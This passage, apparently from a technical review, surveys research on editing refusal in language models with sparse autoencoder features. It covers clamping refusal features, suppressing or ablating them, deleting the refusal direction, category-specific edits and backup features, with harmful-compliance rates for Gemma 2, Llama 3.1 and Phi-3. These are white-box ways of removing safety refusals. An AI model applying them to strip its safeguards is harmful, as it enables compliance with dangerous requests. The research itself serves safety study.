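To check whether the damage was specific to refusal, they then amplified a feature for Western philosophy from the same set of 52. Benchmark accuracy fell at least as much as it had with the refusal feature. The model brought philosophy into unrelated replies and made things up. It credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and it answered a question about cancelling a phone subscription with a discussion of Kant. It still gave the right location for the United Nations headquarters.

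A feature with no obvious connection to safety also caused these losses, so they are unlikely to be simply a side effect of making the model safer. However, one control feature can't show how general the problem is, and the study didn't test a random direction of the same length.

In the 250-prompt search, clamping the philosophy feature raised the measured refusal rate on safe prompts from 6% to 30%, perhaps because the classifier counted rambling, irrelevant replies as refusals. If so, some of the over-refusal measured for the main feature may also be generally confused replies.

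Other work suggests that the damage comes from pushing one feature very hard. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared the SAE features of harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. They then shifted the features that differed most reliably, often tens or hundreds of them, back towards their values without the jailbreak. In four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, this made jailbreaks much less effective and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, but instruction-following got worse, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety.

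Their edit shifts a fixed set of features by fixed amounts, which changes the decoder's output by the same vector for every activation. So an edit can change the activations on every input without ruining MMLU performance, if its direction and size are well chosen.

### The same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, again with an SAE at layer six, and found two promising features. The table gives results for the one that did less damage, in percentages except for the clamp values. The clamp values are lower than Phi-3's, but the two models' values aren't comparable because each SAE has its own scale.

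| Clamp | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81 | 3.07 | 67.95 | 78.85 |
| 1.5 | 72.81 | 6.88 | 65.56 | 81.43 |
| 2.0 | 76.53 | 8.47 | 63.38 | 76.57 |
| 2.5 | 79.97 | 11.85 | 59.09 | 60.65 |
| 3.0 | 82.23 | 16.19 | 53.13 | 7.05 |
| 4.0 | 84.48 | 24.97 | 40.04 | 0.38 |

A moderate clamp of 1.5 raised Llama's refusal rate on unsafe prompts by 13 points and lowered its MMLU accuracy by about 2 points, with no loss on GSM8K. Between 2.5 and 3.0, GSM8K accuracy collapsed, while refusal of unsafe prompts rose by only about 2 points. GSM8K may have collapsed first because its answers take many tokens of working, which gives more chances for a mistake than a multiple-choice question does.

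The summary table in the main text appears to contain a copying error. It lists 60.65% as both the accuracy on GSM8K and the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts. The full results in the appendix list the XSTest rate as 8.00%, the same as for the unedited model, so Llama's over-refusal on XSTest didn't increase at that setting.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret at high clamps. With the other Llama feature clamped at 8, the classifier counted 88% of the replies to unsafe WildGuard prompts as refusals, but the model was probably not refusing in any useful sense, because its accuracy was 1.66% on MMLU and zero on TruthfulQA.

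### Amplifying only when a prompt looks unsafe

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) had already added a dense refusal vector only when a prompt's activations resembled those of harmful prompts. In all seven models tested, this raised refusal of harmful prompts and left refusal of harmless ones about the same, whereas adding the vector to every prompt raised both.

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues applied the same idea to their feature, clamping it to 12 only when the WildGuard classifier labelled a prompt unsafe. Phi-3 then refused 85.90% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.10% of safe ones. It scored 66.19% on MMLU and 84.69% on GSM8K, so nearly all of the capability loss disappeared. With the feature clamped to 12 on every prompt, Phi-3 had refused 96.02% of unsafe prompts. The difference comes from unsafe prompts that the classifier missed.

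This is an impressive improvement, but much of it depends on the classifier. Its training data came from WildGuard, so it may miss more on other kinds of prompts, and attackers can try to fool it. A developer with such a classifier could simply refuse every prompt it flags. The study doesn't include that comparison, so it is unclear how much the SAE adds.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, used the SAE itself to decide when to edit the model. They compared a prompt's average feature activations with a pattern typical of harmful prompts, and edited only when the match was close enough. The edit amplified refusal features and ablated features that supported the harmful answer. In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, it cut the harmful-compliance rate on disguised requests from 90.3% to about 26%, whether they applied it to every prompt or only to matching ones. Editing every prompt lowered scores on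 two hard knowledge benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, by about 5 points each, while editing only matching prompts had almost no effect on them.

Ding and colleagues also tested a version of O'Brien's method on Qwen3.5-4B-Base. It lowered the harmful-compliance rate to 65.0%, but coherent refusals didn't increase, and 19.0% of the replies were degenerate text. The model has had no chat training and rarely refuses anything, so there may have been little refusal for a single set of features to amplify.

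### Why ablation may cost much less

These experiments don't measure the side effects of removing refusal. O'Brien and colleagues mention that clamping a feature to a low value would dampen it, but they don't report setting a refusal feature to zero or below in the main experiments or the appendices.

As in the three-feature example, clamping changes the activations even where the feature is inactive, but ablation does not. Any loss of performance on ordinary questions from ablation would therefore depend on how active the feature is on them.

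An appendix reports the effect of multiplying the strongest Phi-3 feature by a constant instead of clamping it, which allows a rough estimate of the feature's typical activation on benchmark questions. Multiplying by 100 lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1 point and left GSM8K accuracy unchanged, whereas clamping to 10 had lowered MMLU accuracy by 10 points. If the feature's activation had typically been as high as 0.1 on those questions, multiplying by 100 would have raised it to about 10 and should have done similar damage. The activation was therefore probably well below 0.1, and ablating the feature would have removed almost nothing. Multiplying by 250 cut MMLU accuracy to 43.70%, so the feature is still weakly active on MMLU questions.

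*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested both ablating and amplifying refusal features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Ablating a medium-sized set of them changed the residual stream by about 20% of its length and left MMLU and GSM8K accuracy close to the original. Amplifying refusal features enough to change it by 24% cut GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 51%. At the strongest setting, amplification nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 4%. Adding the dense refusal direction at the same strength kept GSM8K accuracy at about 68%, though the model still complied with 14% of the harmful prompts.

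The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the ablation was also a fairly weak jailbreak. It produced coherent harmful replies to only about 17% of the prompts that the model had refused, and ablating larger sets of features did reduce accuracy somewhat. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Luo and colleagues found that ablating refusal features left GSM8K accuracy 44 to 50 points lower than a dense edit of the same overall size did.

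## Suppressing small sets of features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Yeo and colleagues directly compared suppressing features with deleting the refusal direction (directional ablation) in two chat models, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They released the study as a preprint in May 2025 and published a slightly longer version in the Findings of EMNLP that November. Suppressing features did less damage than directional ablation in Gemma and more in Llama, but the two edits differed in ways that make these results hard to interpret.

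The researchers used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public collections of SAEs for the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, respectively. They mainly wanted to find a small set of features that causes refusal, so they didn't try to build the strongest possible edit.

### How they chose the features

Yeo and colleagues first narrowed the search to the few features in each layer whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with the refusal direction. They selected features layer by layer because a single ranking across all layers could miss features in early layers that may cause refusal indirectly, by activating features in later layers.

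They then ranked the candidates by how much each one seemed to affect the first word of the reply. Refusals often begin with "I", so they used this measure:

m = P(first word of a compliant reply) − P("I")

The direct way to find a feature's effect is to take its activation from a run in which the model complies, put it into a run in which the model refuses, and see how m changes. Repeating this for every feature takes too long. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects together:

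estimated effect ≈ (activation when complying − activation when refusing) × (slope of m)

The slope is the rate at which m changes as the feature's activation changes. Backward passes through the network give the slopes for all the features at once. The researchers averaged each slope over several points between the two activations, because the slope at a single point can be misleading. For example, if a model is almost certain to begin with "I", a small change to one feature barely affects that probability, even when a large change would affect it substantially.

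The complying run normally uses a harmless prompt with the same number of tokens as the harmful one. To avoid matching lengths, Yeo and colleagues instead ran the harmful prompt with the refusal direction deleted. Both parts of the search therefore depend on the refusal direction.

In the earlier three-feature example, deleting the direction lowered the refusal feature on the harmful prompt from 3 to 0.6 and pushed the danger feature from 1 to below zero, which an SAE would record as zero. Suppose the slope of m is −0.2 for the refusal feature and −0.05 for the danger feature. The estimated effects are then −2.4 × −0.2 = 0.48 and −1 × −0.05 = 0.05, so the refusal feature ranks higher. The language feature didn't change, so its estimated effect is zero whatever its slope. This means a feature that directional ablation doesn't change can't rank highly, even if it matters for refusal. The researchers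 acknowledge that their candidates are only as good as the refusal direction, and that the approach may not extend to requests on which the model is especially hard to jailbreak.

They suppressed the highest-ranked features on every token of the prompt and reply by multiplying their activations by a negative constant. Automatically generated descriptions link several of these features to caution or a need for approval, but others have no obvious connection with refusal. Even the features most closely tied to refusal had an average cosine similarity of only 0.23 with the refusal direction. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a feature with that similarity accounts for only about 5% of the direction's squared length.

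### How much refusal the features removed

Yeo and colleagues tested the edits on 100 harmful requests from each of the benchmarks JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. Suppressing the chosen features made both models comply with harmful requests. The paper shows the harmful-compliance rate for each benchmark in a bar chart, without printing the numbers.

The published version does give numbers for Gemma at five strengths of the edit, which the preprint lacks. From the weakest edit to the strongest:

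| Harmful-compliance rate (%) | ARC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 29 | 73 |
| 55 | 73 |
| 68 | 73 |
| 75 | 71 |
| 70 | 69 |

The main experiments used the strength that gave 68% because the researchers wanted a clear causal effect with few side effects rather than maximum compliance. The drop from 75% to 70% could be chance, or the strongest edit may have made some replies too incoherent for the HarmBench classifier to count.

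The features could also cause refusals. When the researchers set them to positive values on 100 harmless instructions, both models began to refuse. Llama's replies broke down outside a small range of values.

Yeo and colleagues treat directional ablation as an upper bound and feature edits as attempts to approximate it. This fits their search, which looks for the features that directional ablation changes. But the upper bound is an assumption, and the earlier results from Qwen1.5 0.5B and Phi-3 suggest that it doesn't always hold, since one or two features supplied a better direction to delete in those models.

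### Why simpler rankings did worse

The researchers also tried three simpler ways of choosing features. One was to take the features most similar to the refusal direction from anywhere in the model. This worked on Llama but not on Gemma, and they think this was probably because it favoured features around the layer that the direction came from. Similarity also doesn't indicate whether a feature is active on a given prompt, and multiplying an inactive feature has no effect.

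Another ranking selected the features whose activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. It was the only ranking that did not use the refusal direction. It often selected irrelevant features, and suppressing them could break the model. A feature for the subject of a harmful request may differ greatly between the two sets of prompts without affecting the reply. The SAEs may be part of the problem, since this kind of ranking worked much better in Qwen with an SAE trained on chat data. The ranking may also have been at a disadvantage because, according to the paper's appendix, it averaged over all the prompts, while the main method selected features separately for each prompt.

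The last alternative, attribution patching without the similarity filter, largely failed because it scores features only by their effect on the first word of the reply, and refusal involves more than that. Any feature that makes one opening word more likely than another can rank highly. In Gemma, the top features often concerned creativity or programming syntax. The filter is meant to exclude such features by restricting the candidates to those near the refusal direction.

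### The costs in each model

Yeo and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on text from the Pile and on the model's own replies to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A model predicts its own replies well, so the Alpaca losses are low. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K and ARC, given here in percentages. In both tables, "similarity and attribution" is their own method.

Gemma 2 2B:

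| Edit | Alpaca loss | Pile loss | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 2.852 | 62.2 | 73.7 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.337 | 2.944 | 59.8 | 69.4 |
| Features: similarity and attribution | 0.310 | 2.891 | 60.1 | 72.9 |
| Features: similarity only | 0.321 | 2.940 | 57.6 | 72.1 |
| Features: activation difference only | 1.012 | 4.322 | 23.2 | 63.1 |
| Features: attribution only | 0.353 | 2.916 | 60.0 | 73.8 |

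Llama 3.1 8B:

| Edit | Alpaca loss | Pile loss | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 1.840 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.150 | 1.869 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Features: similarity and attribution | 0.224 | 1.960 | 84.2 | 77.6 |
| Features: similarity only | 0.215 | 1.990 | 84.3 | 77.8 |
| Features: activation difference only | 0.251 | 1.998 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| Features: attribution only | 0.219 | 1.980 | 85.5 | 79.2 |

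Suppressing features with the main method did less damage than deleting the refusal direction in Gemma, but more in Llama. In Gemma, suppressing features raised the Alpaca loss by 0.019 and lowered ARC accuracy by 0.8 points, while deleting the direction raised the loss by 0.046 and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. In Llama, suppressing features raised the loss by 0.079 and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, while deleting the direction raised the loss by 0.005 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Losses on the Pile followed the same pattern.

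On GSM8K, the two edits differ by only 0.3 points in Gemma and 0.2 in Llama, well within the noise for a test of this size. The gap of about 3.5 points on ARC is more likely to be real, especially as the losses are in the same direction in both models.

The researchers write that their method consistently lost the least accuracy, except on ARC in Llama. Their figures support this only for GSM8K in Gemma. On ARC in Gemma and GSM8K in Llama, the features from attribution alone lost less accuracy. But those features removed much less refusal, so the smaller loss isn't much of an advantage.

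Choosing features badly mattered far more in Gemma than in Llama. When features were chosen by activation difference alone, Gemma's GSM8K accuracy fell by 39 points and its perplexity on the Pile rose from 17 to about 75. In Llama, all four feature sets did broadly similar damage, lowering ARC accuracy by 2.5 to 4.1 points. This suggests that much of the damage in Llama comes from something the four edits share, such as the SAEs or the way of suppressing features, rather than the choice of features.

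Yeo and colleagues suggest that Llama may be more sensitive to edits because it is larger. That seems doubtful, because deleting the refusal direction damaged Llama less than it damaged Gemma on all four measures. Arditi and colleagues also found that directional ablation did little damage to much larger models.

Dictionary size could be another reason. The Gemma SAEs have about 32 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, while the Llama SAEs have only 8 times as many. Each feature in a smaller dictionary may respond to a wider range of text, so suppressing one would affect more unrelated text. The study doesn't test this, and the two sets of SAEs also use different activation functions.

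### How fair the comparison is

The researchers derived both the refusal direction and the features from the prompts on which they tested them. They say they wanted to find what causes refusal on those prompts, not to show that the edit works on new ones. The direction is an average over many prompts, so no single prompt has much influence on it, but the features were specific to each prompt, and their ranking depended on the model's likely reply to that same prompt. This probably inflates the features' harmful-compliance rate relative to the direction's. Applying the method to a new request would mean repeating the search, which requires directional ablation.

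Small sets of features chosen for each prompt can also add up to a large set for the whole model. In later work with a different search, Prakash and colleagues chose features separately for each of 861 harmful prompts and found 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. The gap is partly because they searched far more candidates in Gemma. But if prompts also share fewer features in Gemma, choosing features for each prompt would help most in Gemma, where feature suppression looked better.

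It's also unclear whether the performance losses and the compliance rates come from the same edit. A mathematics question doesn't include a harmful prompt from which to choose features. The paper averages the losses over features derived from each of the three harmful benchmarks, which probably means it used one pooled set per benchmark. If so, the features that did so little damage to Gemma might have removed less refusal than the prompt-specific ones.

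Directional ablation acted at every layer, while the feature edits acted only at the layers containing the chosen features. This difference makes it harder for the feature edits to produce compliance, because unedited layers can write refusal back into the residual stream. It should also make the edits less damaging, because they interfere with less of the model. The difference therefore can't explain why feature suppression did more damage to Llama, but it may account for some of the features' advantage in Gemma.

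Directional ablation only removes the activation's component along the refusal direction, while multiplying a feature by a negative constant removes the feature's contribution and then adds some in the opposite direction. This addition probably increases both compliance and damage to the model. Setting the features to zero might have damaged Llama less, but it would also have been a weaker jailbreak.

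The most serious problem is that the researchers didn't compare the edits at equal rates of harmful compliance. An edit that removes less refusal will often do less damage, as attribution alone did on ARC in Gemma. If deleting the refusal direction made Gemma comply with more than 68% of requests, as the idea of an upper bound implies, then suppressing the features did less damage partly because it removed less refusal.

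The test of different strengths in Gemma suggests that matching the two edits on how much refusal they remove would probably shrink the features' advantage on ARC, and might eliminate it. When feature suppression reached 75% compliance, ARC accuracy was 71%, only a point or two above the 69.4% with the direction deleted. At the strongest setting, accuracy was about equal for the two edits. If deleting the direction achieved more than 75% compliance, none of the five strengths would have matched it. Llama had no such test, but if the features removed less refusal there too, a matched comparison would make them look even worse.

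Other comparisons on small Gemma models are inconclusive. Luo and colleagues found feature ablation far more damaging than a dense edit in the same Gemma model, but they matched the edits by size instead of compliance. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Feature edits produced higher average compliance and did much less damage than removing the refusal direction. However, removing the direction lowered MMLU accuracy by 41 points, so the direction was probably a poor one.

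## Whether features can be confined to one category of harm

Deleting the refusal direction makes a model comply with many kinds of harmful requests. Suppressing sparse autoencoder features might affect fewer kinds. For example, a company that makes tools for security researchers might want a model that answers questions about malware but still refuses to write hate speech. If separate features caused the refusals about malware, suppressing only those features would produce that behavior.

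### What a selective edit would have to show

An edit is selective if it lowers refusal in the category it targets and leaves it unchanged in the others. To test this, an experimenter could make a table with a row for each category whose features they edit and a column for each category of request they give the model. The harmful-compliance rates below are invented to illustrate such a table.

| Features edited | Fraud requests answered (%) | Hate speech requests answered (%) | Privacy requests answered (%) |
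|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fraud | 70 | 10 | 5 |
| Hate speech | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| Privacy | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 85 | 80 | 80 |

In this example, the fraud and hate speech edits are selective, but the privacy edit removes almost as much refusal in the other two categories as in its own.

One row isn't enough to show that an edit is selective, because refusal is harder to remove in some categories than in others. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed all the features they had found for each of seven categories, compliance was lowest for adult content and child abuse in both Gemma and Llama. A weak edit that isn't specific to any category might therefore look selective because it raises compliance on fraud but not on adult content. In the invented table, each of the first two edits has its largest effect on its own category, which a difference in difficulty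 can't explain.

The experimenter should also count refusals and harmful answers separately. If an edit made the model respond to hate speech requests with nonsense, a classifier that detects real compliance would give those responses a low score, and the model would seem to be still refusing. Some spillover into other categories is legitimate, since a request for help with a fake charity belongs under both fraud and economic harm.

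Yeo et al., Prakash et al. and Joad et al. all studied refusal features by category, but none report this table for feature edits. Joad et al. come closest, but they tested dense directions, and on only two broad groups of requests, one of which has little to do with safety. An experiment by Yeo et al. answers part of the question.

### Shared and specific features

Yeo and colleagues used CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories. They kept the seven categories whose questions the models refused more than 80% of the time: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, and adult content. For each category, they ran the same search as in their main experiments, but averaged the scores over all the prompts to get a single feature set.

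The shared features are the seven in Gemma and ten in Llama that appeared in all seven sets. The remaining features in each category's set counted as specific to that category.

For each category, the researchers then compared the effects of suppressing the shared features, the category's own specific features, and specific features from other categories. Suppressing the shared features removed the most refusal in every category, even though each specific set was at least as large as the shared one. Suppressing the specific features did little in Llama but more in Gemma, perhaps because some of Gemma's specific features are also active on the last tokens before the reply, where they could affect refusal directly.

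The paper plots these scores but doesn't give their values, and its text doesn't say which categories' features worked on which other categories. The overall result is still discouraging for anyone who wants a selective edit, because the features that most influence refusal remove it in every category.

The shared features are probably not specific to CatQA. Repeating the search prompt by prompt on WildJailbreak, a different set of harmful requests, produced feature sets that overlapped with the shared set by more than 60%.

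But the experiment probably underestimates what specific features can do. To isolate the effect of each group, the researchers held the shared features at their original values while suppressing the specific ones. If specific features cause refusal by activating shared features, this blocks their effect. We would then expect a weak result in Llama even if the specific features were perfectly selective. Someone using such an edit in practice would let the shared features' values fall too.

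The search also favoured shared features because it considered only candidates close to the refusal direction. A feature for one narrow subject could help trigger refusal even if it had no similarity to that direction. The specific features that passed the filter had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.23 for the shared ones.

The label "specific" is also loose, because a feature missing from only one of the seven sets would count as specific to each of the other six. Yeo and colleagues note that some features outside the shared set appeared in more than one category, often those for violence, legal terms or consequences. They suggest that a model might go from harm to legality to consequences before refusing, but they don't test this. If they are right, many of the features they call specific would be poor targets for a selective edit, since fraud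 and violence both have legal consequences.

### How topic features could trigger refusal

Yeo and colleagues explain their results with a two-step mechanism. Specific features, which they also call harm features, detect what a request is about, often on the word that reveals the topic. These activate the shared features, which are most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt and make the model refuse. Editing the shared features would affect every category of harm, while editing specific features might affect only one.

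To test this, they suppressed each category's harm features and let the shared features respond. They measured the change as

suppression rate = (activity before − activity after) / activity before

On average over the seven categories, the shared features' activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random features instead lowered it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The probability that the reply would begin with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

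The random sets were a less demanding control than their size suggests. They were 100 times as large as the sets of harm features, but most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so they may have contained few features that could have any effect. The fall in the probability of "I" is also weak evidence, because the search had picked the harm features for their estimated effect on that probability. The fall in the shared features' activity is more convincing, although in Llama more than a third of it might come from disturbing the model in general.

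About half of the activity remained, which may be enough to cause a refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total activity of its shared features is above 2, and an openly harmful request normally raises it to 5. Halving that leaves 2.5, so the model still refuses. A threshold like this might explain why the probability of "I" fell less in Llama than in Gemma, although the shared features lost about the same proportion of their activity in both.

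The paper doesn't report how often the models complied after this edit, or whether suppressing the harm features for fraud, for example, left the shared features active on requests about violence. Those two measurements would have been enough to fill in the table.

Jailbreaks provide another test of whether refusal features depend only on harm features. Yeo and colleagues took disguised harmful requests that both models tended to answer, had GPT-4o rewrite them in openly harmful terms, and kept the rewrites that the models refused. In Llama, the shared features were 40% less active on the disguised requests than on the open ones, while the harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the differences were 73% and 49%. The shared features in Llama therefore seem to depend on something besides the harm features that the search found, such as how the request is framed. If so, an edit that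 acts only on the topic would have a limited effect.

### Triggering refusal with a topic

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) searched directly for topic features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They measured how strongly the model's activations at layer 15, on the last token of the prompt, pointed along the refusal direction. They then calculated how much this measurement would change if the activations at layer 5 moved slightly along each feature's decoder direction. Unlike the search by Yeo and colleagues, this method can find a feature whose direction is very different from the refusal direction but which still leads to activation along it ten layers later.

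They wrote three harmless prompts that came close to triggering a refusal. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person, one asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and one asked how to get a client to transfer payment for a service. Gemma answered all three. The features that would most increase refusal mostly represented a more sinister reading of the prompt:

| Prompt | Some of the features that would most increase refusal |
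|---|---|
| Hugging | sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| Bacteria experiment | death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Client payment | scam, hiding, fake |

The features that would most reduce refusal of the hugging prompt included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings.

When the researchers added one of the sinister features to the prompt's activations, Gemma generally refused and gave reasons that matched the feature. It declined to help scam people when they added the scam feature, and warned of a potentially dangerous pathogen when they added the infectious disease feature. They didn't edit the reply's activations, so the feature presumably changed how the model represented the request and didn't simply put words into the answer.

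The reasons the model gives for refusing are weaker evidence than the refusals themselves, because a model made to refuse will produce some objection, as with the model that called yoga dangerous. Adding the plain refusal direction to the payment prompt also produced a warning about fraud. The researchers call the work preliminary. It covers three prompts they wrote themselves and one early layer they chose arbitrarily.

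This supports the idea that topic features can trigger refusal, but a selective edit has to remove refusal, and a feature that can cause a refusal may not be necessary for one. An openly fraudulent request might activate features for scams, secrecy and forgery together. If any of these can trigger refusal on its own, the model will still refuse after the scam feature is suppressed. Lee, Breck and Arditi expect their method to work less well on requests that the model already refuses, which are the ones where someone would want to remove refusal, because the refusal signal may already be so strong that small changes have little effect.

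### Where the categories might merge

A selective edit has to act where the model still treats the categories differently. The separate directions for harmfulness and refusal suggest an intermediate stage between representing the topic and refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the request harmful. They also found that a model may refuse a request it judges harmless.

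This fits the split between harm features and refusal features, but a general harmfulness direction is no better than a refusal direction at singling out one category of harm. Only knowing what feeds into the harmfulness direction would help with that.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* suggests that refusal in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, depends on a similarly general signal. The study swapped parts of the model's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs, starting with a single direction for harm and widening to a larger set of directions for moral content. Swapping more directions changed the model's moral judgments more, but swapping the harm direction alone changed its refusals about as much as swapping the larger set. If refusal mostly depends on one harm signal, an edit meant to affect only one category of harm would have to act before the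 categories merge into that signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content, so this may vary between models.

The model's activations still contain information about the category of harm, though. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple linear readout to recognise ten categories of harm from the activations on the last token of the prompt. On 982 new harmful requests, the readout's AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. AUROC is the chance that the readout ranks a request from the category above one from outside it. Even at the first layer, the average was 0.903.

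So a model still carries information about the category when it is about to reply, but it may not use this information to decide whether to refuse. The high score at the first layer suggests that much of the information comes from the subject matter of the prompt, which a model would need to represent anyway to write a relevant answer. An experimenter could use a readout of the category to choose when to apply a general refusal edit, much as O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier, but the selectivity would then come from the readout, not the refusal features.

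### Choosing features by their descriptions

An experimenter could try to find the features for one category of harm, such as fraud, by searching for "fraud" in the feature descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, and then suppress the matching features. A language model wrote each description after seeing the texts on which the feature is most active.

Prakash and colleagues tested whether a feature's description predicts the kinds of harm on which it is active. They used the 2,586 unsafe requests in CoCoNot, a collection of prompts that models shouldn't simply answer. These requests are divided into offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, privacy violations and copyright violations. For each feature their search had linked to refusal in Llama, they recorded every type of harm on which it had a non-zero activation. Most features were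 active on "Dangerous or Sensitive Topics", often along with at least one other type.

This is weak evidence for shared refusal features, because ordinary features behave in much the same way. Prakash and colleagues also checked 23 random features that were active on at least one type of harm, and 15 of them were active on all five. Any non-zero activation counted, so a feature for commas would probably count as active on every type.

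They then asked three people to label 70 features: 40 from their search, the 23 random active ones, and seven random features that weren't active on any of the five types. The annotators saw each feature's description and the five texts on which it was most active, and ticked every type of harm that applied, or "None". Each feature's final label was whatever at least two annotators had chosen. These labels matched the ones based on activations only 13.42% of the time.

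The scoring gave partial credit. A feature active on all five types earned a fifth of a point for each type the annotators ticked, and the paper mentions no penalty for extra ticks. If the annotators had ticked one correct type for every active feature, they would have scored at least 18%. Agreement on active features may be even lower than 13.42%, because choosing "None" for all seven inactive features could have added 10 percentage points to the score.

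The labels based on activations are probably a large part of the problem. A feature that is strongly active on punctuation and once, weakly, on a request about privacy would get the privacy label, which a sensible annotator would reject. Prakash and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs might have features that match human intuition better, but they didn't test any. They also didn't suppress the features for one type of harm and test the model on the others, so the study measures how well descriptions predict activity and provides little evidence about how selective an edit would be.

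Descriptions are an unreliable guide to which features to suppress. A description is based on the texts where a feature is most active, but suppressing the feature affects every text where it is active. Descriptions can also miss features that matter. Of the 110 Llama features that remained after Prakash and colleagues pruned their candidates, only 14 had descriptions related to harm, violence, safety or sex. Another 22 were described as punctuation features, and more than half fitted no clear group.

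The description also depends on which texts the labeller sees. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the same features from several sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when the prompts were about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" when they asked for things the model couldn't do. Someone who saw only the first description might suppress the feature to remove refusals about malware, and also change how the model responds to requests to transcribe a recording.

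Yeo and colleagues found some features whose descriptions matched the words that activated them, such as a feature for risky behaviour that was active on "overdosing". But they warn that a plausible description may be unrelated to a feature's effect, so they test the effect first and read the description afterwards. To check that an edit is selective, an experimenter would also have to test the categories it is supposed to leave unchanged. A feature described as "scam" might also help the model refuse requests about forged documents or fake medicines, which a test on scams alone would not show.

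## Backup features that take over when others are removed

Suppressing a few features won't stop a model from refusing if other features can cause the refusal instead. Prakash and colleagues found signs of this in a study released in September 2025 and published at AAAI in 2026. For each harmful prompt, they looked for the smallest set of features whose ablation made the model comply. Many features in these sets were inactive on the prompt, so ablating them should have made no difference, yet the edit often failed when it left them out. The researchers concluded that these features become active when the edit removes others.

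### The search and its results

Prakash and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, as Yeo and colleagues had done, with SAEs from the same public collections. Their search had three stages:

1. In each layer, collect the features whose decoder directions are closest to the refusal direction. If ablating all of them doesn't make the model comply, collect more.
2. Prune this pool. Stop ablating a small random group of features, and drop the group if this barely changes the probability that the reply begins with "I".
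3. Train a model of how pairs of features interact, and use it to find more features related to those already in the set.

After the second stage, the harmful-compliance rate on 861 harmful prompts was 0.33 in Gemma and 0.70 in Llama. Before the edit, Gemma had answered 4 of the prompts and Llama 71. The paper gives no rate for directional ablation on these prompts, so the results don't show which edit removes more refusal.

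Each prompt had its own set of features, and together the sets contained the 2,538 distinct Gemma features and 110 Llama features mentioned earlier. The 110 Llama features appear to be the entire pool of candidates, judging by the number of layers searched. If so, each candidate survived the pruning on at least one prompt. The pool was the same for every prompt because it depended only on the refusal direction, and the researchers kept it small because Llama's replies soon became degenerate.

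The sets may also be larger than necessary. The pruning test uses the relative change in the probability of "I", which is already tiny once the model complies. A rise from 0.001 to 0.0015 is a 50% change, but the model would still almost never refuse.

As a control, the researchers ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features on each prompt. Llama complied with none of the prompts and Gemma with five. The choice of features therefore matters a lot, although some random edits may have failed only because they made the replies incoherent.

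A simpler method, adapted from O'Brien and colleagues' work on Phi-3, selects every feature that is active on at least a certain number of tokens. It also did much worse, with best harmful-compliance rates of 0.10 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. But Prakash and colleagues describe counting tokens in the prompt, not in a refusal, and they left out the clamping test, so this was probably a weak version of the original method.

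### Silent features that the edit needed

The researchers next checked whether the features they had found were active on the prompts, and report that 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were not. When they left these inactive features out of the edit, the number of prompts on which it succeeded fell by a little over a third in Llama, from about 600 to 372, and by nearly two thirds in Gemma, from about 280 to 103.

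Ablating a feature subtracts nothing while the feature is inactive, so an inactive feature can affect the edit only if it becomes active while the edited model runs. Prakash and colleagues call this the only plausible explanation for such an effect.

For example, suppose a model refuses whenever the total activation of two refusal features is above 2. Feature A normally has an activation of 5 and keeps feature B at zero. When A is removed, B rises to 3, so the model still refuses.

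| Features ablated | Activity of A | Activity of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Refuses |
| A | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| B | 5 | 0 | Refuses |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Complies |

Ablating B alone changes nothing, but the edit to A fails without it.

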